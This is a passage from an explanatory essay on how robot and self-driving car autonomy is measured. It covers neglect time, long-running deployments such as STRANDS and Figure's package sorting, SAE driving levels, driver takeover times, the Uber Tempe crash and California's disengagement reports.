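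Because of these delays, an operator may do better with fewer robots than the maximum. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people search simulated buildings for bombs, alone or in pairs. People working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots active and found 5 bombs, while people in pairs averaged 2.19 active robots and 3.56 bombs each. The difference in bombs found wasn't statistically significant, and Whetten and colleagues concluded that a lower fan-out need not mean worse performance. But people in pairs found 29% fewer bombs each, and only eight people worked alone, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

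Their computer model gives a better reason for spare capacity. An operator with spare time can attend to a robot before it reaches the threshold, which keeps the robot's performance higher. In the model, total performance peaked when operators used only half their capacity. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning would apply equally to someone running several coding agents.

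### When intervening early makes things worse

In all of these formulas, an operator's attention helps a robot or at least does no harm. But attention can hinder a swarm, in which many robots coordinate by reacting to one another. Suppose a swarm is partway through forming one shape when its operator decides on another. The swarm may reach the second shape sooner if the operator waits than if the operator sends the new command immediately. Researchers call this "neglect benevolence".

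In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested whether people could judge when to send such a command. They found that people could learn to get close to the best timing, and that showing them how near the robots were to agreement could help. A long interval without intervention in such a swarm may reflect the operator's skill as much as the robots' independence.

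### Average performance and rare disasters

Neglect time records when a robot's performance crosses the threshold, but not how well the robot performs before then. One robot might work perfectly for nine minutes and then stop, while another drops to just above the threshold within seconds and falls below it after nine minutes. Both have a neglect time of nine minutes, though the first gets far more done. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) proposed also reporting a robot's average performance while the operator ignores it, which would distinguish the two robots.

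Average performance still barely reflects rare disasters. Suppose that once in every 1,000 periods of neglect, the robot in the tidy warehouse, with its threshold of 45%, drives off a loading dock soon after the operator turns away. Its performance in that period is zero, which lowers the average over all 1,000 periods by only 0.1% and shortens the measured neglect time by about half a second. Yet an operator running ten of these robots would begin 60 periods of neglect an hour and lose a robot off the dock about every 17 hours. The measured neglect time would be the same if a falling robot injured someone.

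The early experiments couldn't have detected such a risk. Olsen and Wood acknowledged that their simulated robots never crashed, although they expected any loss of trust from real crashes to shorten activity times. Crandall and colleagues scored only progress towards a goal, but suggested that designers could set the threshold differently, for example at the point where they are "90% confident that the robot won't fail". That would improve on using average performance, but it would be far too lax here. With a 10% chance of failure in each period of neglect, the operator with ten robots would see about six failures an hour.

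A stricter requirement would also take much more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a robot crashes in fewer than one in 1,000 nine-minute periods, researchers would have to observe about 3,000 such periods, or 450 hours of neglect, without a crash. The 120 sessions in Crandall and colleagues' main simulator study totaled 20 hours.

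## Robots left running for days and weeks, 1998 to 2026

The students in the neglect-time experiments guided their robots for ten minutes at a time. Other roboticists put robots in public buildings and kept them running for days or weeks, long enough for rarer faults to appear. An early example was Minerva, a tour-guide robot that spent two weeks in 1998 at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History and drove more than 44 km among visitors.

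Robots on rougher ground broke down often. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy collected failure records for search-and-rescue and military robots, and reported in 2005 a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours. People steered many of these robots throughout, so the figure measures how long the machines kept working, not how long they could run unsupervised.

### Four deployments in working buildings

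STRANDS, a European research project, aimed to develop indoor robots that could run for weeks. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) describes four deployments. In two, run with the security company G4S, a wheeled robot patrolled an office, looking for open fire exits and for people moving in unusual ways. In the other two, a robot in a large care home for elderly people in Vienna guided visitors, accompanied walking therapy and showed the daily menu and news on a touch screen. The robots could drive for about 12 hours on one charge and returned to their charging stations by themselves.

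| Deployment | Runs | Combined length of runs | Longest run | Distance | Tasks completed | Autonomy percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care 2014 | 18 | 20 days 19 hours | 7 days 3 hours | 28 km | 1,985 | 39% |
| Security 2014 | 18 | 21 days | 6 days 19 hours | 21 km | 963 | 18% |
| Care 2015 | 5 | 27 days 8 hours | 15 days 6 hours | 23 km | 865 | 54% |
| Security 2015 | 2 | 35 days 3 hours | 28 days | 44 km | 4,631 | 51% |

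Together, the runs lasted 104 days and covered 116 km. Hawes and colleagues measured what they called total system lifetime, which is how long a system stays available for autonomous operation. It resets to zero if the robot suffers a failure it can't recover from, or if an expert has to intervene without the robot having asked. An expert intervention is one that the people on site couldn't easily carry out themselves. Time spent charging overnight counts toward the lifetime.

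A robot that never left its charger could therefore have a very long lifetime, so the project also reported an autonomy percentage, the share of permitted working time (usually office hours) that the robot spent on tasks. In 2014, the security robot's autonomy percentage was less than half the care robot's, but its longest run was only eight hours shorter.

If office hours were eight hours a day on 20 working days, the robot in the 28-day run was allowed to work for 160 of the 672 hours. It spent 51% of that allowed time on tasks, which is about 82 hours, or 12% of the run. Some of those tasks weren't demanding. Showing information on a screen could take tens of minutes with hardly any driving, and a robot displaying the menu in an empty corridor still counted as on task. Hawes and colleagues acknowledged that neither the length of a run nor the share of allowed time spent on tasks reflects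 how good the service was.

### What ended a run

The project aimed for a 15-day run in 2014 and reached seven days. Most failures that year came from software that crashed or locked up. For 2015, the team improved how its programs handled errors, so that a fault in one was less likely to bring down others. It also had the robot restart crashed programs automatically. The average run rose from 28 hours to nearly nine days, and the longest came within two days of the new 30-day target.

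That 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a problem that a firmware update later fixed. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software, four because of faults in other software or hardware, and one because a decorator switched the robot off.

If the aim is to measure how long the robot lasts before it fails, the decorator's run is a censored interval, because nothing had gone wrong with the robot. Counting six failures instead of seven raises the 2015 average from 214 hours to 250. Both averages are rough because the runs varied widely in length. The two security runs, for example, lasted 28 days and about 7 days.

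### Getting unstuck

Driving failures particularly threatened long runs, because a robot stuck behind a chair can't get back to its charger. When the software detected such a failure, it worked through a list of remedies until one succeeded or the list ran out. The robot might wait and try again, erase temporary obstacles from its map, or turn its camera round and reverse along the path it had just taken. If those didn't work, it repeatedly requested help on its screen and by voice.

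Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no other failure followed within one minute or one metre of travel. These are the attempts in the two 2015 deployments:

| Problem | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Something pressed the bumper | 177 | 148 |
| The robot found no usable path | 707 | 993 |
| The robot got stuck on carpet | 16 | 247 |

Sending more speed to the motors, the remedy for trouble on carpet, worked about 6% of the time. But it succeeded 900 times, and any of the failures it fixed could otherwise have ended a run. If all of them had, the average run in 2015 would have lasted under two hours.

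When something pressed the bumper, a safety switch cut power to the wheels, and the robot had to ask somebody nearby to push it clear. These pushes did not count as the end of a run, because the robot had requested them and they required no expertise. They were still interventions in the ordinary sense, since the robot would have stayed where it was without them. In 2015 the robots operated for 1,499 hours and had 177 successful bumper recoveries, a mean of about 8.5 hours between pushes, compared with 214 hours between the ends of runs. If the robots drove mainly during an eight-hour working day, somebody pushed one clear about every two or three working hours.

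Even 8.5 hours is probably an overestimate, because the robots also asked for help with some of the path failures. The project measured how long a robot could run without help from its engineers. That is useful if the engineers are in another city, but a care home deciding whether to take the robot would also want to know how often staff would have to move it.

Of these figures, the bumper count also comes closest to measuring risk. Each press meant that the robot had touched something or been touched, and the count does not distinguish a desk from a person's leg. A robot can have a long lifetime and still make many such contacts. As a precaution, the robot cut power to its wheels after a press, then asked for a push so that the run could continue.

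The robots' surroundings were also easier than a busy office or care home might suggest. The team mapped the building beforehand, restricted the robot to known good routes and marked some areas as off limits. The robot recorded how long each stretch of route took and how often it got through, then favoured stretches that were likely to be passable at that time of day. It could therefore run for longer partly by avoiding places where it had got stuck. Distinguishing this from better driving would require a separate score for the environment, like the one in ALFUS.

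### When passers-by do part of the work

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots were designed to rely on bystanders. These wheeled robots carried things and escorted visitors around university buildings, but they had no arms, so they asked people to press the lift buttons. A CoBot waiting for help had not failed, and it continued its trip once someone pressed the button.

Four CoBots drove 1,006 km in 1,279.5 hours over three years, according to figures quoted by Hawes and colleagues. Their 3,199 runs averaged about 24 minutes, and because they couldn't recharge themselves, even their longest runs would have lasted hours rather than days. The CoBots averaged 786 metres per hour of operation and the STRANDS robots 46, largely because the STRANDS hours included nights and charging. The CoBot project was trying to cover distance while STRANDS was trying to make a single run last, and each did far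 better than the other on its own measure.

Suppose an armless robot makes 20 trips between floors in a ten-hour day. Its engineers never intervene, but bystanders press two lift buttons for it on each trip. A log of engineers' visits would show ten hours without an intervention, while a log of all human help would show a button press every 15 minutes on average. If each press takes five seconds, the bystanders together spend less than four minutes helping, which may be reasonable for a robot that works all day. The arrangement would work poorly at night, when the robot could wait outside a lift for hours with nobody there to ask.

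Relying on bystanders also leaves it unclear who is responsible for watching the robot. A passer-by who presses a button has not agreed to check whether the robot should be going to that floor. In the Vienna care home, the people near a stuck robot could include residents with severe dementia, who might not understand its request or know whether it was safe to push. An operator's log should record who helped as well as how often.

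### Long runs by robots that learned their tasks

The museum, office and campus robots mostly drove around. By 2025, companies were reporting that robots that handle objects had run for many hours. This work is harder to sustain because a dropped or crumpled object can leave the robot in a situation it has never encountered. These robots use learned policies, which are programs trained on examples and practice to turn camera images into movements. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which also take instructions in words.

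Dyna Robotics had its robot fold napkins for 24 hours. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that it folded more than 700 napkins at 60% of human speed, with a success rate above 99.4% and no human intervention. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) gives the total as more than 850. At 700 napkins, the robot averaged about one every two minutes, which implies that a person would need more than a minute for each. That seems slow, so the robot may have been idle for part of the day, or the speed comparison may have covered only part of the job.

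At a 99.4% success rate, four or five of the napkins came out wrong, or roughly one every five hours. The run continued, so those failures didn't leave the robot permanently stuck, which matters as much as the success rate. Robotics and Automation News reports that earlier models succeeded around 80% of the time on complex tasks and often got into states they couldn't recover from. If every failure stopped the robot, an average run would last five attempts at 80% and about 167 at 99.4%, far short of 700.

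*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a Physical Intelligence robot that made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. It also folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours and assembled boxes in a factory. The company's website describes a day of making coffee from 5:30am to 11:30pm, which is 18 hours. If both accounts refer to the same day, the robot presumably had breaks.

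In timed espresso trials, the robot had 200 seconds to grind and tamp the coffee, pull a double shot and serve it. A spill or a dropped filter handle counted as a failure, and the robot succeeded in at least about 90% of trials. A run of "13 hours straight" could therefore include many failures. If the robot worked continuously and took the full 200 seconds each time, it would make 234 attempts in 13 hours, and a 10% failure rate would mean about 23 failures, or roughly one every half hour.

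Some of the human help came before the run, during training, when expert operators could take over the robot remotely to correct its mistakes. In each of two rounds of practice at assembling boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 600 trials without such help and 360 with it. These corrections were part of development and are not a reason to discount the later runs, but a customer with a different box might have to pay for more of them. A log that begins when the finished robot starts work would leave them out.

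### Two hundred hours on a loop

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, livestreamed the longest of these runs in May 2026. Its robots loaded small packages onto a conveyor, turning each one so that its barcode faced the belt. The company had planned to run them for eight hours, but they sorted 249,560 packages over more than 200 hours, or about one every 3 seconds, according to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). In a ten-hour contest, an intern sorted 12,924 packages and the robots sorted 12,732.

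Unlike the STRANDS robots, Figure's were busy nearly all the time, but their work may not have been useful. An investor described the conveyor as a large loop that kept bringing the same packages back, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. If so, the robots handled packages a quarter of a million times without sending any on to a destination. The loop also returned the packages to be sorted again, which a person would otherwise have had to do. In a real warehouse, somebody also has to deal with damaged parcels, awkward shapes and jams.

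The 200 hours are the running time of the whole sorting station, where three robots took turns, one working while the other two charged. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a stuck robot resets itself and that one with a fault can leave for maintenance while another takes over. This arrangement can run for a long time even if the robots are fairly unreliable. If each is out of service 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three are out at once only 0.1% of the time. This is a good way to run a warehouse, but the result gives little information about how often a robot needs repair or how much work the repairs take.

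When Adcock reported "zero failures" for the first day, he was evidently counting only mistakes that stopped the work. The roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed out packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt.

According to OODA Loop, Figure meant to continue the stream until a robot physically broke down. The 200 hours are therefore a censored interval, meaning that the robots were still running when it was recorded. If stoppages occur at a constant rate, 200 hours without one implies, with 95% confidence, a mean of at least 67 hours between stoppages of the station.

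Announcing the test beforehand made it more convincing than a run published afterwards, because a company can choose which runs to publish. A robot that averages 20 hours between failures has about a 30% chance of getting through 24 hours without one, so a company that tries three times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one day without a failure to publicise.

### Help behind the scenes

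Companies describe the absence of people in different ways. Figure denied that anyone was controlling its robots remotely. An uncut video makes hidden editing harder, but a camera pointed at the conveyor can't show whether anyone is waiting outside the frame. Dyna's phrase "without human intervention" leaves it unclear whether anyone refilled the stack of napkins or emptied the bin. Physical Intelligence's coffee machine needed beans, water and clean cups, which people may have supplied. Someone may also have been on call during a run without interventions, as remote staff are for driverless cars.

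Refilling a stack of napkins may not count as an intervention, since the robot continues the same task. It is still work, and it limits how long a person can stay away. If a stack holds 100 napkins and the robot folds one every two minutes, somebody must return every 3 hours 20 minutes, even if the robot never makes a mistake.

Regular use is better evidence than a demonstration, because customers have to supply the materials and deal with the failures. Dyna's robots work in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online. That is shorter than the 24-hour run, but much more relevant to someone thinking of buying a robot.

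Google DeepMind's factory trial, announced in November 2026, was closer to ordinary work than Figure's loop. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots made by Apptronik took loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The work is repetitive, but a misplaced bracket can cause trouble further along the line. The robots had a success rate of 96%, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The same AI model did less well at some other tasks, with success rates of 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

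DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line ran, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技. Without those details, it is hard to estimate from the 96% success rate how much of a worker's time the robot would take up. The rate might be per bracket or per full container. Suppose a container holds ten brackets and the robot places one every 30 seconds. A worker would then have an error to fix about every 12 minutes if the rate is per bracket, or about every two hours if it is per container.

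## Driving automation levels: who must take over, and how soon, 2014 to 2026

A car whose software fails at motorway speed needs a person or other software to take over within seconds, whereas a misplaced bracket can wait until a worker notices it. The usual classification of driving automation depends on who has which duty, including who acts when something goes wrong, and not on how long the system runs.

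The classification comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards. Phrases such as "level 4 robotaxi" refer to it, and engineers usually call the document J3016. The first edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), defined only the top three levels in detail. Later editions focused more on the people involved, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024). The latest edition appeared in September 2026.

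### Dividing up the driving

The 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* starts from the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as motorways in dry weather. If the system fails or leaves those conditions, somebody or something has to perform the fallback, which is either to keep driving or to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

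The levels assign these duties:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person, usually after an alert | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
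| 5 | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver could manage |

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway and reaches a crash that blocks its lane. At level 2, the driver should already have seen the crash and be ready to steer or brake. At level 3, the driver may have been reading, and the car alerts them to take over. At level 4, the car may invite them to take over, but if they are asleep, it must stop safely by itself.

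The person at level 3 doesn't have to watch the road but must be "receptive", which SAE compares to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The person must also respond to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even if the car gives no alert.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) keeps the six levels and still defines them by these roles, but replaces their short names with plainer descriptions. Level 2, previously "partial driving automation", is now driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". SAE warns that the new descriptions are not the definitions.

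### Why a long drive doesn't raise the level

A system counts as driving automation only if it performs its part of the driving task on a "sustained" basis. SAE International defines "sustained" by events rather than by a minimum duration. The system has to keep working between and across things that call for a response, such as other vehicles and lane markings. Conventional cruise control is level 0 even if it holds a car at 60 mph for three hours, because it does not respond to anything outside the car. Adaptive cruise control, which slows down for the vehicle ahead, is level 1 as soon as the driver switches it on.

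A shuttle that drives itself around a fenced loop for five minutes can be level 4 if it can perform its own fallback. SAE notes that airport shuttles on enclosed courses have met this description for decades. A car that goes 1,000 miles without a correction, about 15 hours at 65 mph, is level 2 if the driver has to keep watching. If the driver keeps watching, the car's unsupervised operating duration is zero.

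SAE says that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, and that the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. Poor performance by the user or the car doesn't automatically change the level. For example, a level 3 user who has fallen asleep still has the duty to take over, and a level 5 car that can't handle a particular road doesn't automatically drop to level 4.

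SAE also classifies a prototype of a level 4 system as level 4, even while a test driver has to supervise it constantly. This is reasonable for describing a product under development, but it means "level 4" does not show whether a particular car on the road today needs supervision.

### Ten seconds to take over

Time matters most at level 3, because the person needs some warning before taking over. SAE International says only that the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it requests a takeover. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which countries use to approve automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally a controlled stop, if the driver doesn't respond. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request begins before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

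The original rules, which took effect in 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds. The amended rules allow lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, at which a car travels 361 metres in the same time.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take hold of the controls. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were using a handheld device. When the car requests a takeover, the UN rules require it to suspend anything on its own screens that is unrelated to driving, but the driver may still be holding a phone or a book.

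An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people take back control in a simulator when there was no emergency, and reported in 2017 that they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for people who had only been watching and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest might have hurried in an emergency, but a regulator can't assume that all of them would.

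If 100,000 cars each made one takeover request a day and one request in 1,000 went unanswered for 10 seconds, 100 cars would begin a minimum risk manoeuvre every day, and some would have nowhere to stop except a traffic lane.

A driver can also take the wheel quickly and still drive badly. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds' warning reacted faster than those given 7, but generally handled the situation worse. In a 2014 study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that people needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation handed back control. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. The 10-second rule specifies when the car may stop waiting for the driver, and a driver who meets it may still be steering badly half a minute later.

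### Why rarer failures are harder to catch

Level 2 has no equivalent of the 10-second warning. The driver is supposed to notice the problem, perhaps before the software does, and act immediately, which becomes harder as the software improves.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. People must then watch for the automation to fail, which they do badly, and take over when it does, which requires skills they have had little chance to practise. Bainbridge argued that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may therefore require the most investment in operator training.

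Part of Bainbridge's evidence came from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each of the next three.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for a tool in a task resembling airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Drivers have more to look at than a dial or a series of still images, so these percentages don't apply directly to driving.

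In a test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), drivers supervised a car that steered and braked reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Despite instructions about the system's limits or reminders to supervise it, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

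The effect on overall safety depends on how much worse the supervision gets. Suppose a car needs a correction every 10 miles and its driver misses 1% of them. An uncorrected failure then happens every 1,000 miles. If better software reduces the need for corrections to one every 1,000 miles, but the driver pays less attention and misses 30% of them, an uncorrected failure happens about every 3,300 miles. The 100-fold improvement in the software has made uncorrected failures only about three times rarer.

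If the original driver had missed only 0.2% of failures, uncorrected failures would have been 5,000 miles apart, and the improvement would have made the combination of car and driver worse. This wouldn't be visible in the driver's log, because a missed failure produces no intervention. The log for the improved car would have one intervention about every 1,400 miles, which looks better than the true 1,000 miles between failures.

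### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and published its report in 2019:

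| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was likely and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
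| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It also couldn't classify her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake or swerve violently. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator was the main protection against software errors.

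The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. At the car's speed of about 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop, so the operator would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

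The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked recordings of operators, although it could have. The NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

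Uber was developing the car to carry passengers without a driver, so under SAE's rule for prototypes its software would have counted as level 4 that night, even though it depended on constant human supervision. A log of interventions would have been equally unhelpful, since it would have recorded 19 uninterrupted minutes before the operator touched the wheel. Herzberg might have lived if the operator had looked up and braked four seconds earlier, but the log would have shown the same interruption.

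### Numbers that look like a ranking

SAE International describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels and don't rank merit or sophistication, and it forbids fractions such as 2.5. But many people assume that a higher level means a better car. This is understandable, because SAE numbered the levels from 0 to 5, named level 5 "full driving automation", and describes a "step-wise progression through the levels" in the same document.

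The ranking can mislead buyers in either direction. Audi once planned to offer level 3 driving in traffic jams. *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was giving its largest SUV hands-free driving at level 2. A level 2 feature that works for a whole motorway journey might save a driver more effort than a level 3 feature that works only in jams, but it would not let the driver read a book.

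Companies have also given level 2 products names that suggest a higher level of automation. Tesla sold "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for cars whose drivers had to keep watching the road, and in December 2025 California's motor vehicle regulator adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading.

Better names might not stop drivers from overestimating these systems. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group that insurers fund, surveyed about 600 regular users of level 2 systems. Of those who used General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise had a less suggestive name than Autopilot and a camera that checked whether drivers were watching the road, but it also let them take their hands off the wheel, which may have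 influenced them more than the name did.

Some critics want categories that tell drivers what to do with their hands and eyes. In 2023 Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed four: eyes on and hands on, eyes on and hands off, eyes off and hands off, and no driver. Drivers can understand these more easily than numbered levels, and without reading a 41-page document.

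SAE's levels are more useful than the term "eyes off" because they specify whether people can go to sleep. At level 3 they can't, because they must respond to an alert, while at level 4 they can. Hand position is also a poor guide to who is responsible for driving. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the public, tells people using level 1 and 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". SAE also notes that monitoring the road doesn't require looking at it continuously, since ordinary drivers glance at signs and radios.

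The experiment by Victor and colleagues supports SAE on this point, because drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. But it doesn't support expecting buyers to work out their duties from a level number. The plainer descriptions in SAE International's 2026 edition are a sensible compromise. For example, they say that a person must drive at level 3 after an alert or an evident malfunction, and that human driving at level 4 is "not needed to mitigate risk".

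William Widen and Philip Koopman, who work on liability for automated vehicles, proposed making testing a separate category. That category would have described the Tempe car better than a level or an instruction about hands and eyes, because its label would have included the need for a trained and attentive operator.

SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, but governments are attaching legal consequences to them. Huang (2026) reported in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* that the draft would make the carmaker liable for violations and crashes while level 3 driving is active. This would give carmakers a reason to care how long a handover takes, because a crash could happen after the alert but before the driver takes over. It might also encourage some to keep a capable system at level 2, where the driver must supervise it.

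### How often help is needed, and how bad a failure would be

One level 3 car might require its driver to take over every five minutes and another every two hours. Both meet the definition, but only the second would let the driver get much work done. A level 4 car never depends on a passenger for safety, but it might stop several times a day because it can't determine how to proceed. It remains level 4 even if it needs remote assistance each time, because SAE doesn't count advice from remote staff as driving.

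The definition of fallback doesn't specify how safe the stop must be. SAE International allows a minimal risk condition to be a stop in the current lane if circumstances require it. Such a stop might delay a few cyclists on a quiet campus road, but on an unlit motorway another vehicle could hit the stopped car from behind.

The levels don't reflect how much damage a vehicle could do, either. A 3-tonne shuttle at 15 mph and a 36-tonne lorry at 65 mph could both be level 4, but the lorry has about 225 times as much kinetic energy. SAE says that an accurate description needs the operational design domain as well as the level. The domain would show the difference in speed, but not the weight of the vehicle or the chance that its software fails.

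SAE International says that J3016 is not a safety standard, so regulators have to assess safety risks separately. The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). China released its own mandatory safety requirements in August, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported.

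## Miles per disengagement, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, California began requiring companies to report how often a person had to take over from the self-driving cars they were testing on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year until 2026. Journalists and campaigners divided each company's miles by its takeovers, called disengagements, and ranked the companies by the result. Miles per disengagement is a mean time between interventions with miles in place of hours, so it has all the problems of that measure, and California's rules added a few more.

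### What counted as a disengagement

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, counts a disengagement in a car with a test driver when autonomous mode switches off because the technology has failed, or when safe operation requires the driver to switch it off and take "immediate manual control". In a car with no driver, a disengagement is any case in which someone's safety requires switching the technology off.

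Under this definition, a driver braking because the car is about to run a red light counts as a disengagement, but taking the wheel to pull into a petrol station does not. Taking over because the car seems a little close to a cyclist might count, and the company decided whether to report it.

Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January, normally covering the 12 months through November. It listed the autonomous miles each car drove each month. For each disengagement, it gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. The DMV suspended one company's permit for failing to file, according to CollisionWeek.

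Companies could leave out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulations, as well as any system below level 3, which excluded driver-assistance features. They could also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to sell rides to the public. This exemption came to cover most of the driving. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Waymo reported only 3.3 million test miles for the last full year. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have extended the reports to deployed cars, but it did not become law.

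### The published figures

Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) treated a fall from 341 disengagements in 2015 to 124 in 2016 as a sign of progress. The company's cars did over 95% of the autonomous test driving in California in 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. The other eight companies testing that year had the remaining 2,454 disengagements and averaged less than 14 miles per disengagement.

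Waymo's miles per disengagement changed little in 2017, based on the numbers in CDRinfo's *Latest DMV Report Shows Self-driving Cars May Still Need a Driver* (2018). The figure rose to about 11,000 miles in 2018, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). The Robot Report published 2020 results for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calculated the most recent figures from the DMV's data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

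| Company | Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| Waymo | 2017 | 352,544 | 63 | 5,596 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 2020 | 102,521 | 63 | 1,627 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The 2025 figures come from the last set of reports, which the DMV released in February 2026. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). About 4.2 million of these were driverless, up from 552,895 the year before, according to Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders*. The 2025 miles in the table add up to 4.7 million, so they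 probably cover only testing with a driver on board.

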